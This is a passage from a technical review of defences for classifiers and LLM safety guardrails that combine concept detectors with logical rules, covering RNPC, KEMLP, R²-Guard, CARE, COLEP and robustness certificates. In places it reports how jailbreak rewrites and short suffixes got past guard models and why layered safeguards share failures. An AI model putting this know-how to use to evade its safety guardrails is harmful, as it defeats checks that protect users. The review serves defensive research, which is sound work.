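On sums of five digits, an attack on one digit with a budget of 0.11 cut the original version's accuracy to below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. At that budget, the network misread the attacked digit almost every time, so RNPC was usually right despite the error. Without an attack, the two versions were about equally accurate. RNPC took about half as long to process the images, because it evaluates the circuit only for listed combinations. On the faces, both versions withstood the attacks well and RNPC had no clear advantage.

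RNPC's lead was largest when the number of attacked attributes was within the radius. It was up to 45 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative on three-digit sums with one digit attacked, and 37 points more accurate on five-digit sums with two attacked. Beyond the radius, its lead tended to shrink but did not disappear.

That remaining lead may depend on the type of attack. The attacker tried to make each digit misread but didn't choose the wrong reading, and three digits misread at random are unlikely to match the same rival combination. An adaptive attacker would steer the digits towards one rival combination, as happens automatically in the two-sign example. Chen and Zhao did not test such an attack.

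They did test radii other than the one the formula gives. For five-digit sums the formula gives 2, and accuracy under attack was highest at that value. With a radius of 5, every neighbourhood contains every combination, so the image no longer affects the answer, and accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack. This classifier is useless, yet it is perfectly robust by the measure in Chen and Zhao's theorems, which is how far an attack can move the output.

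One of those theorems gives RNPC a smaller upper limit on this movement than the original version, if the attribute networks contain enough randomness. The limit for RNPC is e^(Kε) − 1, where K is the number of attributes and ε measures how strongly a small change in the image can affect each network. In the accompanying experiment ε was 0.5, so the limit for five digits is about 11.2. The movement can never exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that setting, although RNPC did better than the original version in the test.

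### Datasets with the classes kept apart

These results depend on a large distance between classes, which Chen and Zhao built into their datasets. Of the 100,000 possible five-digit strings, they allowed only ten, such as 63746 and 09531. No two of these strings have the same digit in the same position, so one correctly read digit identifies the whole string and its sum. In ordinary addition, where every string is possible, changing one digit changes the sum, so the distance is 1 and the radius is 0.

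The original collection of German traffic signs also has a distance of 1. To raise it to 3, Chen and Zhao selected 29 types of sign and merged them into four classes. One class contains all eight speed limits from 20 to 120, so the classifier cannot tell them apart, which a real car would need to do.

Even with this larger distance, RNPC did no better than the original version on traffic signs. An attack on one attribute of these signs also damages the others, so several attributes could be wrong at once, which is more than a radius of 1 covers.

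To reduce this spread, Chen and Zhao used adversarial training. They altered images to cause errors in one randomly chosen attribute at a time, then trained on both the altered and the original images. Afterwards, both versions of their classifier were more accurate than conventional concept models at every attack budget. However, they describe this training only for their own two versions, so some of the advantage may come from the training instead of the circuit.

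Chen and Zhao suggest two ways to increase the distance in other datasets. A designer can repeat an attribute in the labels, which raises the calculated distance. But if one network supplies every copy, an attack that misleads it makes all the copies wrong. The designer can also add new attributes that help separate the classes, which requires people to label the images again.

### Why a guardrail's radius is zero

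The formula implies that RNPC's method cannot correct any errors in a guardrail with a rule like self-harm ⇒ unsafe, though this is an inference that Chen and Zhao did not test. Under that rule, a message that belongs only to the category self-harm is unsafe, while a message that belongs to no category is safe. These two combinations differ in one concept, so d is 1 and the radius is 0.

Adding more categories doesn't change this, because d depends on the closest pair of combinations. R²-Guard has 35 categories, but a single true category is enough to change the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe". A larger radius would make the neighbourhoods overlap, and the combination with no true category would count as a near miss for "unsafe".

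Some harmful messages differ from safe ones in more than one concept. If a message expresses an intent to self-harm, both self-harm/intent and self-harm should be true, so both would have to change to leave no category true. A single error then produces a combination that fits neither verdict. The logical layer can detect the error but cannot identify which concept is wrong, which is why the three-variable example depended on which score was more extreme. To correct one error, the layer would need three concepts that are true of the harmful message and false of the harmless one.

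A guardrail could instead block every message whose concepts conflict. It would then only have to detect errors, for which a distance of 2 is enough. But it would also block a harmless message whenever one detector wrongly reported a narrow category in it.

### Several detectors for one category

An operator could create the missing distance between correct outputs by running several detectors for each category. If k detectors look for self-harm, their correct outputs for a harmful and a harmless message differ in k places. A guardrail that flags a message when at least t of them report self-harm can tolerate k − t misses and t − 1 false alarms. With five detectors, it tolerates two of each if the threshold is three, or four misses and no false alarms if the threshold is one.

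R²-Guard already has self-harm categories from OpenAI, LlamaGuard and Aegis, so some of the necessary detectors exist. But the number of detectors doesn't show how often several fail at once. Suppose each of three detectors misses 10% of attacked messages. If they fail independently, a majority vote misses 2.8%. If half of each detector's misses come from wordings that fool every detector, and the rest are independent, the vote misses about 5.8%, and adding detectors can't bring that below 5%.

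*Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) measures how much separate networks can help in image classifiers that use the same radius formula. Each network answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, and the answers together form a codeword for the class. An earlier version of this defence had a reported accuracy of 57.4% under attack on CIFAR-10's images of everyday objects, but a later adaptive attack reduced it to less than 5%.

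The networks in that earlier version shared many layers. Philippon and Gagné built 16 networks with codewords that differ in at least 8 places, enough to correct three errors. Under the strongest attack that limited the change to each pixel, accuracy was 1.4% when groups of four networks shared layers and 26.4% when all 16 were separate. Ordinary ensembles fell to almost zero. Separating the networks helped, but the attack still succeeded on most images.

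For language models, the evidence that different safeguards fail on different inputs is weak. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards around the chatbot Vicuna-7B, including a guard model, two classifiers that read the chatbot's activations and a filter for improbable text. The researchers first ran the same attack twice on the unprotected chatbot and compared which of 100 harmful requests succeeded. The correlation between the two runs was 0.62. They then ran the attack against each safeguard, and no pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from 0.62. Much of the overlap occurred because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others.

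The attack produced a new prompt for each safeguard, so these correlations measure whether the same requests got through. A vote depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same message, which the correlations don't measure. When the safeguards received the same attacked prompts, four of the seven let almost all of them through unchanged. Most of the protection came from the guard model, which cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. The guard model let through 19% against an attacker model that rewrote its own prompts with a thirtieth of the search budget.

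Detectors from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, as in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, and in this study they did so even when their developers and architectures differed. The 60% figure doesn't carry over directly to detectors, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always agree, but it suggests that models often go wrong for similar reasons.

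Extra detectors can also add little when nobody is attacking. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) combined harmful-content classifiers built on different language models. The best combination, of three models, raised the average F1 score from 86.7% to 87.7%. Combining models from different families tended to work better than combining those from the same family.

### An earlier design with auxiliary detectors

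Before RNPC, Gürel and colleagues tried to use simpler detectors to correct the errors of a fooled network. Their 2021 system, KEMLP, has a main network that identifies a road sign and auxiliary detectors that look for features such as an octagonal border. A permissive rule infers the sign from a feature (octagon ⇒ stop sign), while a preventative rule infers a feature from the sign (stop sign ⇒ octagon). Each rule has a weight, and KEMLP chooses the most probable sign, much as a Markov logic network does.

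Gürel and colleagues prove a condition under which the whole system is more accurate than the main network alone. Let there be n auxiliary detectors of each type, and let α* be the main network's average accuracy on clean and attacked images. The condition is

γ > √[4 ÷ (n + 1) · ln(1 ÷ (1 − α*))]

where γ measures how much more often the detectors support the right answer than the wrong one, averaged over their number. It must hold for clean and attacked images separately. More detectors make the condition easier to meet, while a more accurate main network makes it harder.

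For example, suppose half the images are attacked, and the main network gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong. If each auxiliary detector supports the right answer 80% of the time when it should and the wrong one 30% of the time, the condition holds once there are 14 detectors of each type. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition assumes that the detectors' errors are independent once the true sign is known, so 14 copies of one octagon detector would be no better than a single copy, even though they would satisfy the formula.

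In the experiments, KEMLP used 18 auxiliary models and 24 rules to recognise 12 types of sign. Before most of the auxiliary networks received an image, a non-neural program reduced it to the sign's border or the outline of its symbol. Their input therefore differed from the main network's, although both came from the same photograph.

KEMLP's most striking result was on 40 images of stop signs with adversarial stickers added digitally, where it identified 87.5% of the signs, compared with 5% for the main network alone. Both identified every sign without stickers. But the stickers came from an earlier attack on the main network and were not adapted to fool the auxiliary detectors. A main network trained on images with small adversarial patches identified 90% of the stickered signs without any rules, one more sign than KEMLP, though it missed 5% of the unaltered signs. With both this training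 and the rules, the system identified every sign, with or without stickers.

### Better rules or harder detectors?

Gürel and colleagues also compared rules with adversarial training under attacks that changed pixel values. KEMLP contains steps that standard attacks cannot optimise through, so they trained a single network to imitate the whole system and attacked the imitation. Kang and Li later did the same with R²-Guard. The table gives accuracy for different main networks, with and without the rules. The numbers 4, 8, 16 and 32 are the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

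| Main network | Rules | No attack | Attack of 8 | Attack of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 99.4% | 60.5% | 24.3% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 98.3% | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Trained on attacks of 4 | No | 97.9% | 88.3% | 46.6% |
| Trained on attacks of 4 | Yes | 97.9% | 89.6% | 51.6% |
| Trained on attacks of 16 | No | 84.5% | 81.5% | 70.1% |
| Trained on attacks of 16 | Yes | 94.7% | 86.4% | 68.4% |

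Mild adversarial training helped more against these attacks than the rules did, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by only 1.5 points. The rules added little to a network with that training. The rules were more useful after stronger adversarial training, when they restored much of the accuracy lost on clean images, but they slightly reduced accuracy under the largest attack.

The rules looked better when the attacker had full access to the main network but ignored the auxiliary detectors. With an attack of 8, the rules raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 43.1% to 71.8%, slightly above the 68.9% of the mildly trained network without rules. All these figures may overstate KEMLP's performance, because Gürel and colleagues tried several settings for its assumed share of attacked images and reported the best results. With one fixed setting, KEMLP still improved on the main networks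 in most tests.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. A network trained on pixel changes of up to 8 identified only 37.5% of the stop signs with stickers. The network trained on patches scored 28.8% under a direct pixel attack of 8, less than the ordinary network's 43.1%. Adversarial training is also slower, since each altered image in this study took 40 attack steps to produce.

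The training should also attack each detector separately. Philippon and Gagné point out that an attack on a whole ensemble only has to fool enough members to change the answer, so the other members learn little from the attacked images. They therefore attacked each network individually during training and report that this made the ensemble more robust. Sinha and colleagues similarly aimed their training attacks at the concepts instead of the final label.

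RNPC takes much less compute to add, because it needs no retraining and runs faster than the original version. But it helps only if the concepts already contain enough redundancy, and in a guardrail they usually don't. Adding redundancy would require new detectors, new labels, and evidence that the detectors fail on different messages. Adversarial training needs no redundancy, so it is better suited to a guardrail with one detector per category.

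However, the figures for adversarial training come from images, and attacked text is harder to train on. A slightly altered image of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, so a program can produce training images without anyone checking the labels. A rewritten prompt may no longer ask for anything harmful, as with the water gun, so someone has to check it before it becomes a training example. A detector can also learn to recognise an attack's style instead of the harmful request, as Granite Guardian apparently did when it flagged every safe request set in a fictional scene. The training data would therefore also need harmless messages rewritten in the same style.

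## What do robustness certificates for logical layers guarantee?

A robustness certificate covers every attack within a stated limit, whereas a test covers only the attacks someone has tried. Several of the defences described so far did well until someone designed an attack for them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) defines a certificate as a worst-case guarantee for an input x and a radius r: the system provably gives the same answer for every input within distance r of x, and otherwise abstains. The guarantee holds even against an adaptive attacker who knows the detectors and the rules, as long as the attacker stays within r.

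### Two bounds in a row

Computing a certificate for a system with a logical layer usually takes two steps. The first bounds how far each detector's score can move when the input changes by a given amount. The second finds the lowest probability of "unsafe" that the system could produce from scores within those bounds.

Consider a guardrail with the single rule c ⇒ u, of weight 5, where c is a category such as self-harm and u is the verdict "unsafe". Suppose the first step shows that an attacker can move the score for c only between 0.7 and 1, and the detector's own score for u only between 0.35 and 0.45. With u and c standing for those scores, a Markov logic network gives

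P(unsafe) = u ÷ [u + (1 − u)(1 − c + c·e⁻⁵)]

Lowering either score lowers P(unsafe), so the worst case is c = 0.7 and u = 0.35. P(unsafe) is then 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.305), or about 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail flags the message whatever the attacker does within the limit. If the attacker can lower c to 0.3, the lower bound drops to about 0.43 and the certificate fails.

The rule matters here because the score for u stays below 0.5. A second category d can also help, through a rule d ⇒ u with the same weight. If the scores for c and d can each fall to 0.3 but no further, the lower bound is 0.52 and the flag is safe again. But if every category score can fall to zero, these rules don't raise the bound above the lowest possible score for u.

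A failed certificate does not prove that an attack exists. The calculation assumes that both scores can reach their worst values together, but there may be no single altered message that causes this.

For images, the first step often uses randomized smoothing. The operator runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and averages the scores. A small alteration has a limited effect on this average because the noisy copies of the original and altered images largely overlap. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the average score is g, then any alteration of total size C leaves the average between

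Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − C ÷ σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + C ÷ σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The size C is the Euclidean distance between the two images. The bound holds for any network.

The table applies it to the one-rule guardrail, starting from average scores of 0.74 for c and 0.40 for u.

| Size of change | c is at least | u is at least | P(unsafe) is at least |
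|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.13σ | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 0.5σ | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| σ | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The certificate stops holding once the change to the image reaches about a third of the noise level σ. More noise would extend it to larger changes, but would also make the image harder to recognise, so the scores would probably start lower.

### The first certificates for detectors with rules

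*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents this two-step method for systems whose detectors feed a Markov logic network or a similar model. The figures below are from the 2020 version, though a revised one appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. Bo Li, one of R²-Guard's two designers, worked on this paper and the two that followed it, CARE and COLEP.

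The second step is hard in general. A Markov logic network computes its answer by summing over all possible worlds, which is a problem in #P, a class of problems that involve counting solutions. Yang and colleagues prove that checking the robustness of such a network is at least as hard as computing its answer, because anyone with a fast program for the check could run it repeatedly to estimate the answer. A certificate is therefore practical only for layers that are small or simple enough to compute exactly.

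For those layers, they derive a bound. Let Z₁ be the total value of the worlds where the verdict is "unsafe" and Z₂ the total value of all worlds, so that P(unsafe) = Z₁ ÷ Z₂. If ε lists the changes to the scores, then for any numbers λᵢ

ln P(unsafe) ≥ min over ε of [ln Z₁(ε) + Σᵢ λᵢεᵢ] − max over ε′ of [ln Z₂(ε′) + Σᵢ λᵢε′ᵢ]

Bounding the numerator and denominator separately makes the calculation manageable, but the two bounds may require different scores. In the one-rule example, the smallest numerator is 0.35 and the largest denominator is 0.62, which gives a bound of 0.57 instead of 0.64. The λ terms cancel when both parts use the same scores, and well-chosen values of λ penalise a mismatch. Since every choice of λ gives a valid bound, a program can try many values and keep the best bound.

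Yang and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 18 kinds of primate. They trained 25 detectors, one for each kind and one for each of seven larger groups, such as apes and monkeys. The rules stated which kinds belong to which groups and which groups exclude each other. The table gives results for σ = 0.25, with a single smoothed network as the baseline.

| Size of change | Detectors attacked | With rules: certified and correct | With rules: certified but wrong | Single network: certified and correct |
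|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 85.0% | 10.0% | 53.1% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 60.3% | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 76.2% | 8.7% | 20.2% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 34.2% | 2.0% | 20.0% |

The certificate assumes that the attack reaches only a randomly chosen share of the detectors, but in practice every detector would receive the same altered photograph. The single network's results barely depend on that share, so it seems to have faced the attack every time, while at least half of the other system's detectors did not. The large advantage that the rules appear to give also shrinks quickly as the share grows.

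A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong, as the "certified but wrong" column shows. At the smaller budget with 10% of detectors attacked, the system with rules gave one image in ten a wrong answer that no permitted change could alter, while the single network had no certified wrong answers. In a guardrail, such an error would be a harmful message that passes and would still pass after any permitted change.

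In a second experiment, three classifiers based on the language model BERT read financial news and extracted a share's closing price, its percentage change and whether it had risen or fallen. The rules required the three to agree. Yang and colleagues lowered the confidence of every classifier's top answer by a fixed amount. With a reduction of 0.5, the system had a certified correct answer in every case with rules and in 94.7% of cases without them. With a reduction of 0.9, the figures were 58.8% with rules and 38.4% without.

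The researchers attacked all the classifiers in this test, which makes it more demanding than the primate test. However, it covers only the second step, because they changed the confidence scores directly. The results therefore give no limit on how far rewording an article could move those scores.

### Smoothing the whole system

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) treats the detectors and the reasoning step as a single classifier, rather than bounding each score separately. It runs this classifier on noisy copies of each input and counts the answers. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then no change to the input smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the system's answer. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for example, this limit is 1.16.

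Every detector receives the same noisy copy, so this method accounts for how their scores vary together. It also needs no assumption about the share of detectors under attack. But CARE used up to 1,590 rules, too many for exact inference, so Zhang and colleagues trained a graph neural network to approximate the Markov logic network. The certificate covers the graph neural network's output, which may not always follow the rules.

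The next table compares CARE with the best baseline at the radii the paper highlights. For the first three datasets, the radius measures total change to the image, and for the PDF files, it is the number of yes-or-no features the attacker can change.

| Dataset | Radius | CARE, no change | CARE, certified | Baseline, no change | Baseline, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kinds of animal (AwA2) | 2.0 | 85.4% | 61.8% | 54.0% | 36.0% |
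| 50 five-letter words (Word50) | 0.5 | 97.2% | 73.6% | 55.6% | 24.8% |
| 12 road signs (GTSRB) | 0.4 | 99.6% | 84.4% | 95.5% | 83.3% |
| Malicious and harmless PDFs | 7 | 99.2% | 54.5% | 99.3% | 53.8% |

CARE had most of its lead on animals before any attack. It kept 72% of its accuracy at a radius of 2.0, while the baseline kept 67%. The extra concepts and rules seem mainly to have helped it recognise noisy photographs. On words, CARE kept 76% of its accuracy and the baseline kept 45%. Any three letters identify a word in that collection, so two words always differ in at least three positions, which is the redundancy RNPC needs to correct one error.

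The PDF test is the closest to a guardrail, since the system has to decide whether a file is harmful. It uses 14 concepts, six typical of malicious files and eight of harmless ones. The paper's introduction says that CARE raised certified accuracy from 22.6% to 54.5%. Those figures are for an attacker who can change seven features. In the same setting, a baseline that learned to predict the same concepts without rules connecting them reached 53.8%, so the rules added only 0.7 percentage points. When the attacker could change eight features, CARE's certified accuracy dropped to 13.5%.

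On animals, the reasoning step did improve certified accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a linear classifier that received the same scores, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.8 fell from 75.0% to 60.4%. Adding concept detectors also helped one version of CARE, whose certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 rose from 29.2% with ten detectors to 61.0% with all of them.

Even the largest image radius in the table is small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of about 1.7. Changing the three colour values of 100 pixels by 0.5 each is a change of 8.7, so a certificate for 2.0 does not cover even a small sticker.

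Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. To certify answers with 99.9% confidence, CARE used 10,000 noisy copies of each animal photograph and 100,000 of each input in the other tests. R²-Guard takes about 1.35 seconds per message, so running it 10,000 times in sequence would take nearly four hours.

### A set of answers instead of one

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) certifies a different kind of output, the set of possible labels returned by conformal prediction. This set should contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The system sets the cut-off for including a label using a separate collection of labelled examples, called the calibration set.

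COLEP combines detector scores and weighted rules with essentially the same formula that R²-Guard later used. It first bounds each score by smoothing, then inserts the ends of those ranges into a formula for the final probability. It picks the upper or lower end for each concept according to which side of the arrow the concept is on in its rule. This is fast because it needs no search, but it appears to require each concept to be on the same side in every rule. In R²-Guard, self-harm is to the right of the arrow in one rule (self-harm/intent ⇒ self-harm) and to the left in another (self-harm ⇒ unsafe), so the formula would need changes.

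The certificate can take two forms. If the designers allow for the worst-case scores when they set the cut-off, the sets still contain the true label at least 90% of the time under attack. If they use the ordinary cut-off, a second theorem guarantees a lower rate under attack. Kang and colleagues report that, on road signs, everyday objects and animals, COLEP guarantees a higher rate than an earlier smoothed method without rules, and a much higher one when the allowed change was 0.5.

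COLEP also gave smaller sets of labels than the earlier method when the researchers attacked it with a change of up to 0.25. On everyday objects, its sets had 2.55 labels on average and contained the true label 92.3% of the time, compared with 3.56 labels and 91.0% for the earlier method. The gap was smaller on road signs, with 2.13 labels and 97.0% for COLEP and 2.36 labels and 96.8% for the earlier method.

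These benefits depend on the quality of the rules. Kang and colleagues prove COLEP is likely to beat its main network when the detectors are accurate and the rules separate the classes. If every sign in a collection were octagonal, the rule that stop signs are octagonal would be useless. Even a useful rule may be too weak to correct an error. In the paper's example, a fooled network gives a speed-limit sign a 0.9 probability of being a stop sign, while the octagon detector correctly gives 0. With the weight of 1.5 used in the experiments, this rule alone lowers the probability only to 0.67.

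A set of answers is less useful to a guardrail than a verdict. If the only labels are safe and unsafe, the set {safe, unsafe} always contains the true one, but the operator still has to decide whether to block the message. The 90% rate is also an average over inputs that, before the attacker changes them, come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Someone who writes harmful messages to exploit a weakness in the guardrail is not drawing them from that distribution, so the guarantee may not apply.

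### From pixels to rules without sampling

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) uses intervals instead of random noise. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, it lies in a known interval. A program can then work through the network layer by layer, calculating the lowest and highest value each part could produce, until it has an interval for every detector score.

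The same calculation can continue through the logical layer. Manginas and colleagues compile the rules into a circuit that only adds, subtracts and multiplies, and attach it to the network. Standard verification software can then process the two as a single network.

In their driving example, one network looks for a red light and for a car in front, while another chooses whether to accelerate or brake. The rules require the vehicle to brake in either case, and to do exactly one of the two actions. The probability that it obeys them is

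P = (1 − car)(1 − red) · accelerate + brake

Suppose the scores can range from 0.7 to 0.9 for a car, 0.5 to 0.7 for a red light, 0.2 to 0.4 for accelerating and 0.6 to 0.8 for braking. The lowest result is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.606, which is above 0.5, so the certificate holds. This bound is slightly too cautious because the scores for accelerating and braking always add up to 1, so they cannot both be at their lowest. The true minimum is 0.612. In a large system, many such small gaps can add up.

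An exact answer would avoid these losses but could take far too long to compute. The result changes linearly with each score when the others stay fixed, so its extreme values occur at the ends of the intervals. With n scores, there are 2ⁿ combinations of ends to check, and each check requires a weighted count of the worlds that satisfy the rules. Manginas and colleagues show that the problem is NP^#P-hard, where NP refers to the search over combinations and #P to the count within each one. Compiling the rules once makes each count fast but does not reduce the number of combinations to search.

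They compared their method with an exact search through the circuit on sums of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.01, the exact search could not verify any five-digit sum within 72 hours, even with up to 1,024 threads. The interval method finished every test using one thread. Marabou, a program that verifies networks exactly, took an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit network alone.

The interval method was faster than the exact search and lost little accuracy in the circuit. At ε = 0.001, both methods certified 90.6% of two-digit sums. For five-digit sums, the exact search certified 78.3% and the interval method 76.7%. Both methods used intervals for the network, so this comparison does not measure how much accuracy the intervals lost there.

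These results also suggest that the rules of addition did not make the system more robust. If each digit independently had a 95.2% chance of passing and a sum passed only when all its digits did, the share of sums passing would be 90.6%, 86.3%, 82.1% and 78.2% for two, three, four and five digits. The exact search gave 90.6%, 86.2%, 81.3% and 78.3%. The certificate for the sum therefore seems to depend entirely on the robustness of the individual digits, as in the attacks by Richards and colleagues on the same kind of task.

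On real dashcam images, each check took about 0.09 seconds, but the certified changes were tiny:

| Largest change to a pixel value | Images certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The method may have failed there because the networks are fragile or because the intervals grew too wide, but the results do not show which. Manginas and colleagues expect that training the networks for verification would allow much larger changes.

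The driving certificate also has the problem of vacuous truth. Suppose the detectors miss both a red light and the car in front, scoring each at 0.01, and the other network assigns a probability of 0.99 to accelerating. The formula gives a 0.98 probability that the vehicle obeys the rules, even though it is about to drive through a red light. A certificate would then guarantee that this probability stays misleadingly high under small changes to the image.

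### What the certificates assume

All four certificates depend on a limit to the attacker's change, but they differ in what they keep fixed and in their other conditions.

| Certificate | Change covered | What the guarantee covers | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Total change to an image, or lower detector confidence | The verdict | On images, only some detectors are attacked |
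| CARE, by Zhang and colleagues | Total change to an image, or number of PDF features | The verdict | Enough noisy copies for 99.9% confidence |
| COLEP, by Kang and colleagues | Total change to an image | How often the set contains the true label | New inputs resemble the calibration examples |
| Manginas and colleagues | Change to each pixel | The sum, or obedience to the driving rules | The intervals stay narrow enough |

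The rules must also be the ones the designer intended. Kang and colleagues argue that an attacker can usually reach only the input, so they treat the rules as fixed and leave mistakes in them to a separate check before deployment. If a designer writes refund < 500 ⇒ approved instead of refund > 500 ⇒ approved, a certificate can guarantee that the system consistently applies the wrong rule.

A certificate also does not repair a poisoned detector. If a trigger is larger than the certified radius, the guarantee for the original image does not cover the image with the trigger added. The operator could compute a new certificate for the triggered image, but it might only show that the false answer is stable.

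The 2026 sources address related problems rather than extending the verifier for probabilistic rules. *Bern2Edge* (2026) extracts symbolic rules from a network and certifies an answer if the permitted noise could not trigger a rule with a different answer. On one dataset with ten input values, it certified 42.7% of cases for the rules, compared with 16.0% for the network they came from and 12.4% for a conventional network. The bounds are conservative for all three, so some of the difference may arise because rules are easier to analyse.

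### Rewritten text

None of these certificates covers a deployed text guardrail, and the limits they use do not apply to rewritten messages. Researchers could limit how much a message's embedding changes, but a paraphrase may change the embedding substantially while keeping the request intact.

Some certificates suit text better. The report on *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) cites work on guarantees against substituted words and symbols. These cover attacks that swap individual words for permitted alternatives, but not attacks that give the message a new structure or setting.

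A certificate can also be defined by the number of edits it covers. *Certified Circuits* uses a form of smoothing that randomly deletes items instead of adding noise, and its guarantee holds for a limited number of edits. The paper applies this to collections of examples to find which parts of a network reliably handle a concept. For a text guardrail, a similar certificate for four added tokens would cover the four-token suffixes that defeated LlamaGuard in Bassani and Sanchez's tests. However, a rewrite by PAIR or TAP can replace most of the words in a request, which is far more edits than such a certificate would cover.

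*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) addresses changes of wording directly. The designer lists some rewordings that keep a text's meaning and others that change it. The certificate compares how far each moves the text's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system separates the two groups if every listed rewording that keeps the meaning stays closer to the original than every one that changes it.

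The same paper carries error limits through a chain of components. If component i tolerates an error of mᵢ, and each earlier component j can magnify an error by a factor of gⱼ, the limit for the whole chain is

B = the smallest value of mᵢ ÷ (the product of gⱼ for all j before i)

For example, if the first component tolerates 0.4 and can double an error, and the second tolerates 0.3, the limit is 0.15. In a guardrail, a logical layer that magnifies score changes would reduce the limit for everything after it. The certificate for wording covers only the rewordings on the designer's list, so an attacker can write one outside the list.

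For a guardrail, it might be more natural to limit how many concepts an attacker can change than how many words. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang and colleagues used smoothing to certify bird classifiers against a fixed number of flipped concepts in the program that generates the pictures. A text version could cover any rewording that changes at most, say, two concepts. But someone would have to show that a rewording cannot change more than two, and a single disguise may suppress all the self-harm scores at once.

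LEANGUARD, the guardrail that Sankar and colleagues built for customer-service agents, offers a guarantee that holds however a message is worded, because its rules rely on the service's own records. The guarantee cannot extend to a rule that depends on facts drawn from the message itself, such as whether a user is asking for self-harm instructions.
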